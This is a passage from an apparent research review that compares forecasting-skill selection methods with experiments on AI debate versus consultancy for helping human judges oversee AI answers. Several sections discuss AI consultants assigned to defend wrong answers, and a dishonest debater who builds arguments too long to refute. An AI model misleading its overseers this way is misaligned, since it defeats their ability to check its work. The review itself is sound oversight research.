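After the first year, Mellers and colleagues took the five best forecasters from each of 12 conditions, roughly the top 2%, called them superforecasters, and put them in five teams of 12. The table compares their second-year Brier scores with those of two other groups on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
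| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Elite team | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

These scores use the 0-to-2 scale. On the 0-to-1 scale, the elite teams led trained ordinary teams by between 0.045 and 0.075.

The elite forecasters were also better calibrated than trained members of ordinary teams, by about 1.6 standard deviations judging by the test statistic. Their lead in resolution was about 0.6 standard deviations. Part of the lead in calibration probably comes from the narrow bins described in the section on training, which inflate measured calibration error and resolution more for people who answer fewer questions. A perfectly calibrated person who made one forecast per question and used all 11 bins would still have a measured calibration error of about 0.03 after 61 questions, the average in ordinary teams, and about 0.02 after 95, the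 average in elite teams. The method therefore overstates the elite teams' lead in calibration and understates their lead in resolution.

Mellers and colleagues attribute much of the elite forecasters' accuracy to resolution. They also plotted calibration curves that pool everyone's forecasts, which largely avoids the problem of small bins. On those curves, even the elite forecasters were somewhat overconfident.

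### Talent, company and effort

If the 60 had just been lucky in the first year, their scores would have fallen back towards the average in the second, an effect called regression toward the mean. In *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, Mellers and colleagues (2015) found no sign of this effect two years in a row.

Luck therefore cannot be the main explanation, but talent alone should not have produced this result either. The top 2% of any ranking includes people who were both skilled and lucky. If scores follow a bell curve, such a group averages 2.4 standard deviations better than the mean. If two thirds of the variation in first-year scores reflected lasting skill, as the calculation in the next part roughly implies, skill alone would have left the group with a lead of about 1.6 standard deviations in the second year. The lead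 did not shrink, so something new in the second year probably made up the difference.

The elite forecasters now had better teammates and a title to live up to. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* reports that they were more likely than others to share relevant news and ask their teammates questions. They also made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams and 1.4 among people working alone.

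Frequent updating cannot explain the whole lead, because the lead was largest in the first week. But people who update often may also do more research before their first forecast. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) found in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* that, in a later tournament, the number of forecasts people made at first predicted their future accuracy better than their past accuracy did. Past accuracy became the better predictor only after about 40 questions had closed. The correlation between number of forecasts and accuracy may arise because people who are good at forecasting enjoy doing more of it.

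*Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* later listed finding talented people and grouping them in elite teams as separate reasons for the project's success. But the experiment changed both at once, and the 2014 paper describes no equally good forecasters who stayed in ordinary teams. To separate the two, researchers could pick the best 120 people, tell all of them that they had been selected, and randomly assign half to elite teams and half to ordinary ones. Any difference between the halves would then come from who their teammates were and how that affected what they did.

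Mellers and colleagues offer four mutually reinforcing explanations for superforecasters' accuracy: cognitive abilities and styles, forecasting-specific skills, motivation, and a richer environment. They conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created", but they do not estimate in the abstract how much each factor contributes.

### How many judgments does it take to recognise skill?

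Himmelstein and colleagues studied the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which IARPA launched in 2017. In its second season, 547 paid participants forecast an average of 55 questions each. After adjusting for question difficulty, the correlation between people's accuracy on the first half of the season's questions and their accuracy on the second half was 0.54. A record of about 27 questions is therefore an informative but very noisy measure of skill.

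A standard formula from the theory of psychological tests shows how much a longer record would help. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people. For a record of k questions,

reliability = k / (k + 23)

where 23 is the value that gives a reliability of 0.54 when k is 27. Reliability is then 30% after 10 questions, 68% after 50 and 81% after 100. This fits a rule of thumb in the newsletter *Telling the Future*, in a post called *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, whose author took part in the Good Judgment Project. It takes around 100 questions, the post says, to distinguish consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones.

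Similar numbers apply to people who accept or reject AI answers. In the earlier example of two judges who are right 80% and 70% of the time, the weaker judge's chance of scoring at least as well as the stronger one is about 40% over 10 verdicts, 15% over 50, and 6% over 100.

Picking the best of a large group is harder than comparing two people, because the top scorer has usually been lucky as well as good. Suppose 30 judges are all right 75% of the time and give 24 verdicts each. On average, the top scorer will get 22 right, or 92%, despite being no better than the others. An organisation should therefore test its chosen judges again on new cases before relying on their scores. Choosing people for their calibration takes even more data, because each judge must give enough verdicts at each level of confidence.

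### Tests that predict forecasting skill

Tests could help identify good judges before anyone has a track record. Himmelstein and colleagues gave forecasters tests of reasoning, numeracy and political knowledge, and questionnaires about how they think. Together with age, gender and education, the results explained 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters in the first season and 11% in the second. Once 20 questions had closed, past performance was the better predictor. After 80 questions, the best model, which combined past performance with the other measures, explained 57% of the differences.

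One of these measures was calibration on a political quiz, for which participants stated their confidence in each answer. Those who were more overconfident on the quiz were less accurate forecasters, but the correlation in the first season was only about −.15. This correlation is with forecasting accuracy, so it does not show that people who are well calibrated on a quiz will be well calibrated in their forecasts.

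Tests and questionnaires that only weakly predict a forecaster's accuracy can still improve a crowd's forecasts. Giving more weight to forecasters who scored better on them improved the crowd's Brier score from 0.271 to 0.239 on the scale from 0 to 2. The best method that also used past accuracy reached 0.236. However, the researchers needed the outcomes of earlier questions to decide how much each test should count.

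More recent tests predict forecasters' accuracy much better. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a one-hour test whose scores explain 75% of the variation in accuracy. Sensitivity to base rates and the ability to update a probability on new evidence predicted accuracy even after controlling for general intelligence. The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as known superforecasters.

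The test behind the 75% figure includes real forecasting questions, so the figure doesn't show what cognitive tests achieve alone. *Telling the Future* reports that in an earlier version, the full test explained more than 60% of the variation and the cognitive tasks about 40%. That version was better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best ones. The newer test misses some talent, since a third of the superforecasters did not score above the 75th percentile. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) have developed adaptive tests, which choose the most informative tasks for people at different skill levels.

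All these tests predict forecasting accuracy. An organisation could use them to screen out people who reason badly about probability, but it would still have to check whether the rest are well calibrated on the AI outputs they judge.

### Choosing judges when nobody knows the answers

When an organisation needs to pick judges for questions it cannot answer itself, it can score each judge against the others in several ways.

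The simplest is to count how often a judge agrees with the majority. Suppose each question has two possible answers, a judge is right with probability a, and the majority of the other judges is right with probability m. If their errors are independent, the judge agrees with the majority with probability

a·m + (1 − a)(1 − m)

When the majority is right 90% of the time, a judge with 80% accuracy agrees with it on 74% of questions, and a judge with 70% accuracy agrees on 66%. Agreement then distinguishes the two judges almost as well as accuracy would. When the majority is right only 60% of the time, they agree with it on 56% and 54% of questions, and telling them apart would take a very large number of questions. If the majority is usually wrong, the less accurate judge agrees with it more often and is ranked higher.

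Proxy scoring applies the same idea to probabilities. As Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021) point out, past accuracy is the best predictor of a forecaster's future accuracy, but nobody can calculate it until the truth is known. Proxy scoring uses the crowd's forecast in place of the outcome:

1. Each person privately states a probability f.
2. The organisers combine the other people's probabilities into a crowd forecast c.
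3. They score the person by (f − c)², averaged over many questions. Lower is better.

This ranks people exactly as their expected Brier scores would if c were the true probability of each event.

Proxy scoring, which compares each forecast with the crowd's forecast instead of the outcome, removes much of the luck in ordinary scoring. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one person forecasts 70% and another 50%. The second forecast is worse, but it gets the better Brier score the 30% of the time that the event doesn't happen. If the crowd forecast is 75%, proxy scoring gives the first person 0.0025 and the second 0.0625, whatever happens. But any error in the crowd's forecast affects everyone's score.

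In a third method, reciprocal scoring, each person predicts the average forecast of a separate group, and the organisers score the prediction by its distance from that group's actual average. If people cannot communicate with the other group and do not know what mistakes it will make, their best guess is usually their own estimate of the truth. *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters* (Helmer, 2024) describes a similar study in which participants made a forecast, predicted what both an average forecaster and a superforecaster would say, and could then revise their own forecast.

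According to *Telling the Future*, scoring people against the crowd, or by how well they predict the crowd, works almost as well as scoring them against actual outcomes. The post gives no figures, and it concerns ordinary forecasting questions, on which crowds tend to be fairly accurate.

### Do these scores reward conformity?

When the majority makes systematic mistakes, selecting judges who agree with it can mean passing over more accurate ones. Suppose a group of judges reviews 100 AI answers, and the majority is right on 80 and misses the same kind of subtle flaw in the other 20. One judge always sides with the majority and so is right 80% of the time. Another gets 75 of the 80 ordinary cases right and catches 15 of the 20 flaws. This second judge is right 90% of the time but agrees with the majority on only 80 answers. An organisation that selects for agreement would keep the first judge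 and might drop the second, even though only the second catches any of the flaws.

The same problem appears in the formula for proxy scoring. If p is the true probability of an event and the crowd's error is e, so that c = p + e, then

(f − c)² = (f − p)² − 2e(f − p) + e²

The first term measures how far the person is from the truth. The last term is nearly the same for everyone in a large crowd. The middle term averages close to zero over many questions if the person's errors are unrelated to the crowd's. But if the person tends to err in the same direction as the crowd, the middle term improves their score.

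Proxy scoring also rewards judges for sharing the crowd's miscalibration. In the earlier example of two independent judges who both say 70%, the correct probability is 84%, but a third person who says 84% would score worse against their average than one who says 70%. Extremizing the average first would help, but that requires some questions with known answers. Where the crowd is overconfident, as people who judge AI answers often are, proxy scoring favours overconfident judges. Scoring against the crowd can therefore find people who distinguish strong cases from weak ones, but it cannot show whether the claims they rate 90% likely are true 90% of the time.

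Judges conform more if they know that the organisation scores them by (f − c)², the squared difference between their forecast f and the crowd's forecast c. They minimise their expected score by reporting their best guess of what the crowd will say, so a judge who notices a flaw that others will probably miss has a reason to keep quiet. Reciprocal scoring has the same weakness when it asks judges to predict others' answers, although a separate question about the judge's own view can preserve the dissent. Collecting judgments privately stops people from copying one another but does not remove an error they all share.

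The safest check is again to include some questions with expert-checked answers, especially questions that most judges get wrong. Even a few would show whether judges who disagree with the majority are careless or perceptive.

### How Khan and colleagues chose their judges

Khan and colleagues selected judges by agreement in their debate experiment. They recruited 30 people to answer questions about science fiction stories they could not read, after seeing AI systems argue about the answers. During a week of training, the judges answered 24 easier questions and learned the right answer after each one. The next week, they answered 24 hard questions without feedback. Each week, half of the questions used debate and half used consultancy.

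The researchers knew the right answers but did not use them to select judges, because they wanted a procedure that would also work where no one knows the truth. They removed the quarter of judges who agreed least with the consensus, and everyone whose written explanations they had rated as low in quality. This left 21 of the 30 judges. A quarter of 30 is seven or eight, so poor explanations alone can have removed only one or two of the nine. The researchers rated how well the explanations were written, which is not the same as how well they were reasoned.

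Khan and colleagues then checked the judges' accuracy and found that ranking them by accuracy gave much the same order as ranking them by agreement. This supports the method, but it was almost certain to happen if the majority was usually right, because on a question with two answers, agreement and accuracy differ only when the majority is wrong. If the majority was right on 22 of the 24 questions, a judge's two scores could differ by at most two questions. In the main experiment that followed, 83% of individual judgments were right, and majorities were right more often. The check therefore provides little evidence about questions on which most judges make the same mistake.

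It also compares two scores from the same 24 questions, so it does not show that the chosen judges would do better on new ones. A judge with a true accuracy of 80% would typically score about eight percentage points above or below that by luck. The random assignment of consultants may have added more noise. Judges made far more mistakes when the consultant argued for the wrong answer, so someone who happened to get several such consultants could look like a poor judge. The nine who left took no part in the main experiment, so its results cannot show how much the filter helped.

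The filter also did not use the judges' confidence. During training, the researchers had tried to encourage good calibration by showing judges a score based on squared errors, but many judges misunderstood it and thought they should always state the highest possible confidence. After the filter, the researchers removed the score, told the remaining judges to aim for good calibration, and had them spend one to two hours on a calibration game from the forecasting website Metaculus. Good calibration among these 21 judges in the main experiment could therefore come from the selection, the game or the debates.

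## How do debate and consultancy change a judge's accuracy and confidence?

In three experiments, human judges answered correctly about ten percentage points more often after hearing two opponents argue than after questioning a single consultant. There is less evidence on confidence, and it is less consistent. After debates, judges were underconfident in one experiment, overconfident in another, and a mixture of the two in the third. Only one experiment provides the figures needed to separate the effects of accuracy and confidence on the Brier score. In that experiment, more than half of debate's improvement came from additional correct answers and the rest from better confidence estimates.

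### The two protocols, round by round

The version of debate that Michael and colleagues designed gives the judge a question about a science fiction story and two possible answers, one of them right. The debaters have the story, but the judge never sees it. A debate goes as follows:

1. The judge states a starting probability for each answer, usually close to 50%.
2. Each debater writes an opening statement without seeing the other's. It can be up to 750 characters long and include up to 250 characters of quotations, which the software marks as genuine.
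3. The judge reads both statements, comments or asks questions, and states new probabilities, which the debaters can see.
4. The judge either stops, which makes those probabilities final, or accepts a small penalty for another round, in which the debaters answer the judge and each other.

Consultancy follows the same steps with one expert, who is equally likely to be assigned the right or the wrong answer. The consultant may write twice as much per round as each debater, so the limit on what the judge reads is the same in both protocols.

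Suppose the question is why a captain abandoned his ship. A dishonest expert says he was a coward and quotes a line about his shaking hands. In a debate, the opponent can quote the next paragraph, where the captain has a fever and the crew carry him off. In a consultancy, the judge has to think to ask what happened next, and the consultant can reply with a different quotation.

Two later experiments changed the details, some of which affect how to read the results on confidence.

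| | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues | *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | People, or GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o |
| Questions | Stories the judge cannot read | Stories the judge cannot read | COVID-19 claims, later also climate claims |
| Rounds | Until the judge stops | Three | Three |
| Evidence | Verified quotations | Verified quotations | Web pages, some of them misinformation |
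| Judges | 19 people who also debated | 21 trained and filtered annotators | 68 people with known views on COVID-19 |
| How judges stated confidence | Probability of each answer | Probability from 5% to 95% | Verdict, then a slider from 0 to 100 |

Khan and colleagues also made their AI experts more persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most convincing one. They tested an interactive form of each protocol, in which the human judge could question the experts between rounds, and a static form, in which the judge only read a finished transcript. In static consultancies, another AI had asked the questions.

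### Accuracy

| Questions and experts | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, human experts | 84% | 74% |
| Stories, GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Stories, GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% |
| COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o | 70% | about 60% |

The human experts in the first row were mostly members of New York University's debate team. Their result comes from 154 debates and 96 consultancies (p = .04), but it is weaker than the p-value suggests. The researchers added consultancy four months after the debates began, and the mix of participants changed over that time. The significance test also treats every session as independent, although the same few people judged many of them.

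Khan and colleagues found the same ten-point difference in a larger and better controlled experiment, with 953 judgments on 47 questions. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both the static form (p = .001) and the interactive form (p = .048). People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, so even consultancy helped. Accuracy was identical in static and interactive debates, so being able to question the debaters did not help further.

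Judges in these experiments had no opinion about the stories beforehand. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested judges who did. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19, and the other half believed the virus was man-made and vaccines and masks do not work. They judged claims such as "Pregnant women with coronavirus are at an increased risk of severe illness". Debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among the mainstream judges and 4.7 among the sceptics, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = .13).

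A more serious weakness of the experiment is that the debates had more practised and more careful judges than the consultancies. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then invited the 51 who had engaged most thoughtfully to judge debates. Before hearing any arguments, judges had almost the same Brier scores in both protocols (0.272 for debate and 0.266 for consultancy), so the invited judges probably did not know much more about COVID-19. They may still have been better at weighing arguments, which would inflate debate's lead.

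The later version of the study adds human judges of climate claims and reports a lead for debate of 4 to 10 points across the two topics. The lead on COVID-19 was about 10 points, so the lead on climate was presumably about 4.

The judges' mistakes suggest why debate helps. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 wrong verdicts. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. A judge who hears no contrary evidence cannot easily tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. In 67% of the mistaken debates, the debater with the right answer chose poor quotations. Michael and colleagues also found that these were the most common problems in consultancy and debate, at 52% and 46% of mistakes respectively.

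Better debaters could fix the second problem, but better consultants would make the first one worse. The results so far fit this prediction. When Khan and colleagues selected arguments more strictly for persuasiveness, AI judges became more accurate after debates and less accurate after consultancies. Human judges were also less accurate when weaker models debated. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised judges' accuracy from 78% to 84% in debates and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancies. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right answer.

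All the models in these experiments date from 2023 or 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. The trend favours debate, but it would reverse if stronger models improved more at defending wrong answers than at exposing them.

### Confidence

Michael and colleagues report an expected calibration error of 0.11 after human debates and 0.17 after human consultancies. Small samples inflate this measure. With about 100 to 150 verdicts grouped into ten-point bins, even perfectly calibrated judges would show an error of roughly 0.05 to 0.07. Consultancy had fewer verdicts, but that accounts for only about 0.01 or 0.02 of the 0.06 difference.

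Calibration curves covering the probabilities judges stated in every round show that, below 90% confidence, judges were underconfident in debates between people and overconfident in consultancies with people. Above 90%, they were overconfident in both. Judges who finished debates between people with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time.

Such errors can lower a judge's score sharply. Judges received the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had given the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time they chose to continue. Before that deduction, a judge scores −0.15 for giving the right answer 90%, −1 for 50%, −3.3 for 10% and −6.6 for 1%. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies.

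Without the penalty for extra rounds, these averages would be about −0.8 for debate and between −1.0 and −1.1 for consultancy. Judges in consultancies were right 74% of the time, yet they scored no better than someone who answered 50% to every question. If they had said 74% every time, they would have averaged −0.83. Judges in debates scored higher, but they too would have done better by stating their average accuracy of 84% on every question, which would have given them −0.63.

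Khan and colleagues found that judges were underconfident after debates. Judges gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those verdicts were right. This implies that about 77% of the remaining verdicts were right, although judges had stated only 55% to 75% confidence in them. Rechecking that least certain third would cover about eight of the 12 errors in every 100 verdicts.

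Debate had higher selective accuracy than consultancy at every threshold, and a lower Brier score. Neither result proves that debate judges were better at knowing when they were right, because they were also more accurate overall (88% against 78%). Higher overall accuracy raises the whole selective accuracy curve. It also lowers the variability term of the Brier score from 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.172 to 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.106, so debate's score would be 0.066 lower even if calibration and resolution were the same in both protocols.

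Judges were right much more often in debates than in consultancies but only slightly more confident, which is some direct evidence that accuracy and confidence moved separately. Scores also varied less from judge to judge in debates. Judges differed most when the consultant was defending the wrong answer, so an organisation that relied on consultancy would depend more on which judges it hired.

In the COVID-19 experiment, judges stated their confidence before and after hearing the arguments. Their Brier score, on the scale from 0 to 1, improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. Judges were overconfident under both protocols. After consultancy, they scored much worse than the 0.25 they would have gotten by always saying 50%.

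### How much of debate's gain is better calibration?

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports figures that can be used to roughly separate accuracy from confidence, although the researchers did not do this. Their Brier score compares each judge's slider setting with whether the verdict was right, so its variability term is accuracy × (1 − accuracy). Subtracting that term from the score leaves the calibration error minus the resolution, which measures how well the judges used their confidence.

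| | Accuracy | Brier score (0 to 1) | Variability | Calibration error minus resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 63.2% | 0.272 | 0.233 | 0.039 |
| After debate | 70.1% | 0.231 | 0.210 | 0.021 |
| Before consultancy | about 60% | 0.266 | about 0.24 | about 0.03 |
| After consultancy | about 60% | 0.335 | about 0.24 | about 0.10 |

Debate improved the score by 0.041. About 0.023 of that came from higher accuracy and 0.018 from better use of confidence. The second part could be due to chance. The study gives no margin of error, but a single verdict can score anything from 0 to 1, so an average over 448 sessions is uncertain by perhaps 0.015 in either direction.

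Consultancy's loss of 0.069 is too large to dismiss in this way. Accuracy barely changed, so nearly all of the loss comes from confidence. Whatever the judges' exact accuracy, variability cannot exceed 0.25, the value for people who are right half the time, so at least 0.085 of the final score of 0.335 must be calibration error. This means a typical gap of at least 29 percentage points between stated confidence and the share of verdicts that were right. After debate, the same calculation gives a gap of at least 15 points.

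Judges who had heard a debate were still poorly calibrated. They would have got a better score, 0.210 instead of 0.231, if they had all set the slider to 70 every time. In this experiment, debate helped judges' confidence mainly by avoiding the damage that consultancy did.

The slider may account for part of the error. With only two possible verdicts, confidence in the chosen one should never be below 50%, since a lower number means the other verdict is more likely. But the slider went down to 0, and some people may have used low settings to mean they were unsure. A judge who guesses "true", sets the slider to 10 and turns out to be right receives a penalty of 0.81, compared with 0.25 for a setting of 50. This would make calibration look worse overall, but it would explain the deterioration after consultancy only if more people used the slider this way after talking to a consultant than before.

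### Why did debate leave some judges underconfident and others overconfident?

The simplest explanation is that the COVID-19 claims were harder. The same average confidence can be too low or too high, depending on how hard the claims are. People who state an average confidence of 80% are underconfident by eight points if they are right 88% of the time, as Khan and colleagues' judges were, and overconfident by ten points if they are right 70% of the time, as in the COVID-19 experiment.

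The confidence scales also widened the gap between the results. Khan and colleagues capped probabilities at 95%, so judges who gave the maximum for every verdict would have been overconfident by only seven points on average. Judges who did the same with the COVID-19 slider would have been overconfident by 30 points.

The cap cannot fully explain the difference, though. Michael and colleagues used the same collection of stories without such a low cap, and their judges were right in 88% of the verdicts they gave with at least 95% confidence. Khan and colleagues' judges were right in 94% of the verdicts they gave with at least 75% confidence. Lowering the highest confidence from 99% to 95% would not make a verdict right more often, so the confident verdicts in Khan and colleagues' study must have been more reliable for some other reason.

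The questions are one possible explanation. Khan and colleagues kept only questions whose answers earlier readers had rated as unambiguous. Michael and colleagues estimated that flawed or arguable questions limited accuracy in their experiment to about 92.5%, even for someone who knew the story, so a judge who understood everything and reported 99% confidence would still have been overconfident. Preparation is another possible explanation, because the judges of Khan and colleagues had gone through filtering and one to two hours of calibration practice.

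Whether a judge is overconfident or underconfident depends on more than the debates themselves. Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the same transcripts that their human judges had read, and measured its confidence from its internal probabilities. The model was overconfident, while the human judges were underconfident. The judge, or how the judge reports confidence, must also matter.

Confirmation bias may also have contributed to overconfidence in the COVID-19 experiment, where judges already held firm views. Their Brier scores were poor before they saw any arguments, so at least some of the miscalibration predated them. The judges also could not check the evidence, since they saw citations to web pages but could not open them. The researchers had chosen some of these pages because they supported false claims. The story judges, in contrast, knew that marked quotations were genuine.

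These explanations call for different remedies. If hard questions cause the overconfidence, an organisation needs questions from its own kind of work, with verified answers, to learn how far to adjust its judges' confidence. If lack of practice causes it, calibration training before the debates might be enough. An experiment could test both explanations by training a random half of the judges, then having every judge assess easy and hard debates using the same confidence scale.

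### Is a consultant who is wrong half the time a fair comparison?

People can benefit from trusting an ordinary AI assistant, which is usually right on many tasks, but not from trusting a consultant that is wrong half the time. Critics can therefore object that debate has outperformed a method that nobody would use.

The figures from Michael and colleagues show how much depends on this choice. Judges were right about 60% of the time when a human consultant defended the wrong answer. Since they were right 74% of the time overall, they must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant defended the right one. If the consultant were right with probability q and judges behaved as before, their accuracy would be

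0.88q + 0.60(1 − q)

This gives 74% when q is 0.5 and reaches debate's 84% when q is about 0.86. A judge who knew how reliable the consultant was could do at least as well as debate by always agreeing once q passed 0.84. So the measured advantage of debate could disappear for an assistant that is usually right.

A debate judge, like a consultancy judge, would benefit from knowing which answer the AI favoured. In these experiments the researchers assigned answers to the debaters at random, so the debate judge didn't have this information. Comparing this kind of debate with a trusted consultant would therefore give the consultant's judge an extra clue. A consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time avoids this problem, because the judge starts from even odds in both protocols.

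Michael and colleagues also made this choice because they want to know whether a judge can catch an expert who is trying to mislead. A model's past accuracy offers little protection if the model is wrong mainly where judges cannot tell. On this view, the important result is that dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, however rare such consultants are now.

Both comparisons are useful, but for different purposes. An organisation worried about deliberate deception should compare debate with a consultant that is wrong half the time. One that wants to know whether debate would improve its everyday review of AI answers should compare it with an assistant that chooses its own answer. Judges who trust the half-wrong consultant as they would an ordinary assistant will be overconfident, but the same trust could be well calibrated if the consultant were usually right. Consulting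 an AI in ordinary use may therefore harm people's calibration less than consultancy did in the COVID-19 experiment.

Researchers have tested the more realistic comparison mainly with AI judges. In *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model, the proposer, offers a solution to a problem in logic, mathematics or programming, and a second model, the critic, agrees or disagrees with it. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. In the consultancy version, the judge sees only the proposer's argument for its solution.

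Debate increased accuracy by about 11 percentage points on logic puzzles for two pairs of models, by 7.6 points on programming for one of three pairs, and by 2.5 and 5.0 points on mathematics for two of three pairs. The other three differences could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from the judge rejecting wrong solutions. In one consultancy condition, the judge always agreed with the proposer, so its accuracy of 60.8% was the same as the proposer's.

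The weakest judges gained nothing, apparently because they summarised the arguments without checking them. Even the better judges relied heavily on the critic. For one pair of models, the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it identified) was 0.88 when the critic was right but 0.47 when the critic was wrong, which suggests that the judge was deferring to a second expert more than weighing two arguments.

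In a comment on the work by Elasky and colleagues, Julian Michael objected that a critic who is free to agree makes the format "a scaffolded grader" and not an adversarial debate, and argued that oversight research should test the adversarial case. They accept that their format is collaborative and plan to test both collaborative and adversarial versions. Their results show that a second opinion can help even when the first model is honest and usually right, but they do not show what happens when both models try to win.

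An earlier study of AI judges, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024), was less favourable to debate. When the consultant could choose its own answer, weak judges were about as accurate as the consultant, and more accurate than after a debate in which an opponent had to disagree. A judge who cannot follow the arguments may do best to trust the stronger model, in which case a forced objection only adds doubt. None of this work measures how well a person's confidence matches their accuracy.

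### Experiments in which debate did not help

Two experiments by Alicia Parrish and colleagues in 2022 used the same collection of stories and found that debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Human debaters argued for one or two turns, and judges could skim the story themselves for 90 seconds. Michael and colleagues suggest that their own results differed because their debates could continue until the judge was satisfied, their judges could ask questions, and their judges knew much less than the debaters.

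Later results make the last reason the most plausible. Khan and colleagues found that human judges did just as well without asking questions. AI judges in their experiments were most accurate after one or two rounds, and Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added little to the critic's first statement. Human judges may need more rounds than AI judges do, but a judge who has skimmed the story has another source of information and needs the debaters less. If that reason is right, debate will help least where overseers can partly check the AI's work on their own.

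The comparison with GPT-4 as the expert also found no significant difference, with judges right after 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. These samples are so small that the data are compatible with debate being anywhere from about 15 percentage points worse than consultancy to about 10 points better, so the result does not contradict the later finding of a ten-point gain.

GPT-4 debated badly. In debates, 35% of the text it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people, and judges rated it much lower than people at answering its opponent. Judges' expected calibration error was 0.16 after its debates and 0.17 after its consultancies, so debate improved their calibration no more than their accuracy. When an opponent does not expose false claims, the judge has little reason to revise a verdict or their confidence in it.

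Harder questions may cause a different failure. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people in 2020, mostly on counterintuitive physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could make an argument with so many steps that neither side could say confidently which step was wrong, even though both knew that the argument failed. Michael and colleagues saw little of this in their debates about stories, where a short quotation often settles the question. But their judges were overconfident when they reported confidence above 90%, which is a reason to test whether people who face such an argument on difficult technical questions report being unsure.

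## Do panels of judges add anything to a debate?

Pooling several judges' verdicts after a debate helps most when each judge is usually right and the judges make different mistakes. Human panels gained up to ten percentage points in accuracy in one experiment but only a few in another, where single judges were correct about 60% of the time. Discussing the debate made people more confident without making them more accurate. Panels of AI judges gain little because the models tend to be wrong on the same questions.

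### Debate, consultancy and discussion with 507 people

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, combined AI debate with voting and group discussion, two methods familiar from the forecasting tournaments. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Each participant judged a single case:

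1. The participant chose between two general claims, such as that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound.
2. They chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One pair asked whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely paid for research and then lost interest.
3. They read a debate or questioned a consultant.
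4. They chose again and gave a new confidence rating.

In the supersonic debate, one side cited Concorde's passenger service and a 1973 ban. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The judges had only the debaters' word for these claims, whereas judges in the story experiments could rely on verified quotations.

In one of the five conditions, the final question was about a different point within the same topic. In two others, participants then discussed the debate, either with one to three other people for 3 to 10 minutes or with two AI models.

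| Condition | People | Right before | Right after | Right after discussion | Average confidence at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | – | 57, 73 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | – | 58, 68 |
| Debate, then a different question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | – | 53, 57 |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% | 56, 66, 71 |
| Debate, then discussion with two AIs | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% | 63, 71, 76 |

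These rows add up to 493 people, 14 fewer than the study's total. Of the five conditions, only plain debate improved accuracy significantly (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). In that condition, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way. In consultancy, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one.

The 16-point gain from debate is probably an overestimate, because that group happened to start well below 50%. People in the two discussion conditions also read a debate and answered again before talking to anyone, and at that point they had improved by 11 and 4 points. Across all three conditions, accuracy among 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, as 58 people switched to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one. Ten points is a better estimate, and a gain that large would almost never arise by chance. These people also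 finished ten points ahead of those in consultancy, the same lead as in the earlier experiments, but 80 consultancies are too few to rule out chance.

Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carried over to other questions on the same topic. The 95% interval for accuracy on those questions ran from 49% to 67%, so the data are also compatible with no benefit.

### Separating the vote from the debate

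Carro and colleagues tested voting with people already in their study. They sorted 216 of the 324 participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted their votes. The majority was right in 31 groups before the debate (43.1%) and in 45 afterwards (62.5%). Weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence raised these figures to 33 groups (45.8%) and 47 (65.3%).

Both gains are statistically significant (p = .028), but the test compares votes before the debate with votes after it, so it is evidence that debate helps, not that voting does. The effect of voting is the difference in accuracy between groups and individuals after the same debate. Individuals in the three conditions that supplied the groups were right 58.6% of the time, or 61.3% in a slightly different pool used to analyse confidence. Compared with these two figures, simple voting added between one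 and four points, and weighted voting between four and seven.

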